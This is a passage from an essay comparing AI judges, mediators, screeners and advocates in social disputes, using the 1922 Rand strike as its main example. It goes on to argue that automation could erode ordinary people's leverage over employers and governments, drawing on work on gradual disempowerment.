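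| Design | Where it learns people's interests | Who sets the standard | Who can refuse | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The parties' submissions | Lawmakers, or whoever trains the model | Nobody, except by appeal | Appeals and public criticism of its reasons |
| Mediator | Private statements and criticisms | The participants, by what they will accept | Any party | Participants object to the draft |
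| Screener | The claim itself and evidence about its effects | Whoever chooses the tests | Officials, if it only advises them | Rejected claimants complain, if anyone listens |
| Advocate | Long conversations with the group it represents | The people it has to persuade | Its audience, and the group if it can dismiss the advocate | Opponents reply and the group corrects it |

The 1922 Rand strike shows how much the choice matters. A mediator between the mine owners and the white miners might have found a compromise that both accepted but that harmed Black miners, such as a somewhat narrower colour bar. A judge could have struck down the colour bar, as a South African court did in 1923, but white voters then elected a government that restored it by law. A screener could have separated the white miners' fair complaint about pay from their demand to keep Black workers out of skilled jobs. But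 the government depended on white votes and would hardly have chosen a screener that did this.

A screener's mistakes are also the easiest to miss, since the public may never learn about the claims it rejects. One remedy is to choose claims partly by chance. AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If a screener judged one claim three times as strong as another and only one could get a hearing, a weighted lottery would still pick the weaker claim a quarter of the time. The lottery would give some bad claims a hearing, but also some good ones that the screener had misjudged, and people could then discover the error.

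AI advocates do the most to preserve the information that contestation supplies, because each can spend as long as it needs with the people it represents. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which each participant has an AI representative that deliberates for them, so they don't have to read and reply as the discussion develops. An advocate for Black miners in 1922 could have described the pass laws and the 1920 strike that soldiers broke. But AI may represent people poorly when they can't correct it. *The Deliberative Deficit* cites research in which off-the-shelf models consistently fell short of human participants on a measure of deliberative reasoning. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that the models showed more agreement than the people they stood in for. Models that represent absent groups may therefore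 settle disputes that those groups would have continued.

The most promising arrangement probably combines advocates accountable to each group with a mediator whose proposals people can reject. This would give weaker groups a better hearing, but whether anyone acts on what those groups say would still depend on law, conscience or leverage.

### When institutions no longer need people

AI may also change how much leverage ordinary people have. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies have served people reasonably well largely because they depended on people. Firms needed workers, and workers spent their wages on what they wanted. States needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights. If AI replaces human labour, this dependence weakens, even if nobody intends to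 disempower anyone.

Strikes lose their force when employers can replace strikers with software. Taxes on AI companies could make states more like those funded by oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could make protest easier to prevent. Soldiers have sometimes refused orders to fire, which autonomous weapons would not do. In the threat-of-revolt model, governments extend the vote to avert uprisings, so a government that can suppress any uprising never has to extend it.

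An AI mediator could not make up for this, because its terms must leave each party at least as well off as it would be if talks failed. Suppose an employer and its workers have £100 a week to divide, and a mediator splits the gains from agreement equally between them.

| | Employer's income if talks fail | Workers' income if talks fail | Workers' income under the mediated deal |
|---|---|---|---|
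| The employer needs the workers | £30 | £20 | £45.00 |
| Machines can do most of the work | £90 | £5 | £7.50 |

The mediator is equally impartial in both cases. Automation makes the workers poorer by improving the employer's alternative to a deal.

One reply is that people can have political influence without working. Retired people rarely strike, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. British women gained equal voting rights in 1928 without a serious threat of revolution. These examples show that institutions can outlast the pressures that created them. But the societies in these examples still relied on human workers, officials and soldiers, so they don't show what would happen if almost nobody's cooperation were needed.

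Governments could also spread ownership of AI companies or pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live comfortably this way, but expect them to lose influence over what the economy produces and how the state behaves. People who depend on these payments would also need a way to defend them if a government wanted to cut them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges accounts of this kind by examining the mechanisms behind them, and points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable because replacing most workers could cause unrest or a collapse in consumer demand long before the process was complete, and either could slow AI development. Workers would have the most reason to use their leverage while they could see it disappearing.

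The loss of leverage would weaken bad movements as well as good ones. Neither white miners who wanted a colour bar nor Black miners could shut down an automated mine. Success rates might fall from 40% to 4% for justified claims and from 20% to 2% for unjustified ones. The tracking ratio would still be 2, but 96% of justified claims would fail, and the people who controlled the machines would decide most questions without any contest.

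The timing of reforms therefore matters. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote was valuable to the poor because it would outlast the threat that had won it. A right to an independent advocate, or to a binding decision from an impartial judge, would also have to outlast the pressure that won it. Employers and governments are more likely to grant such rights while they still need people. Even then, a later government may take the rights back once the pressure has gone, as France's did with the vote in 1850.
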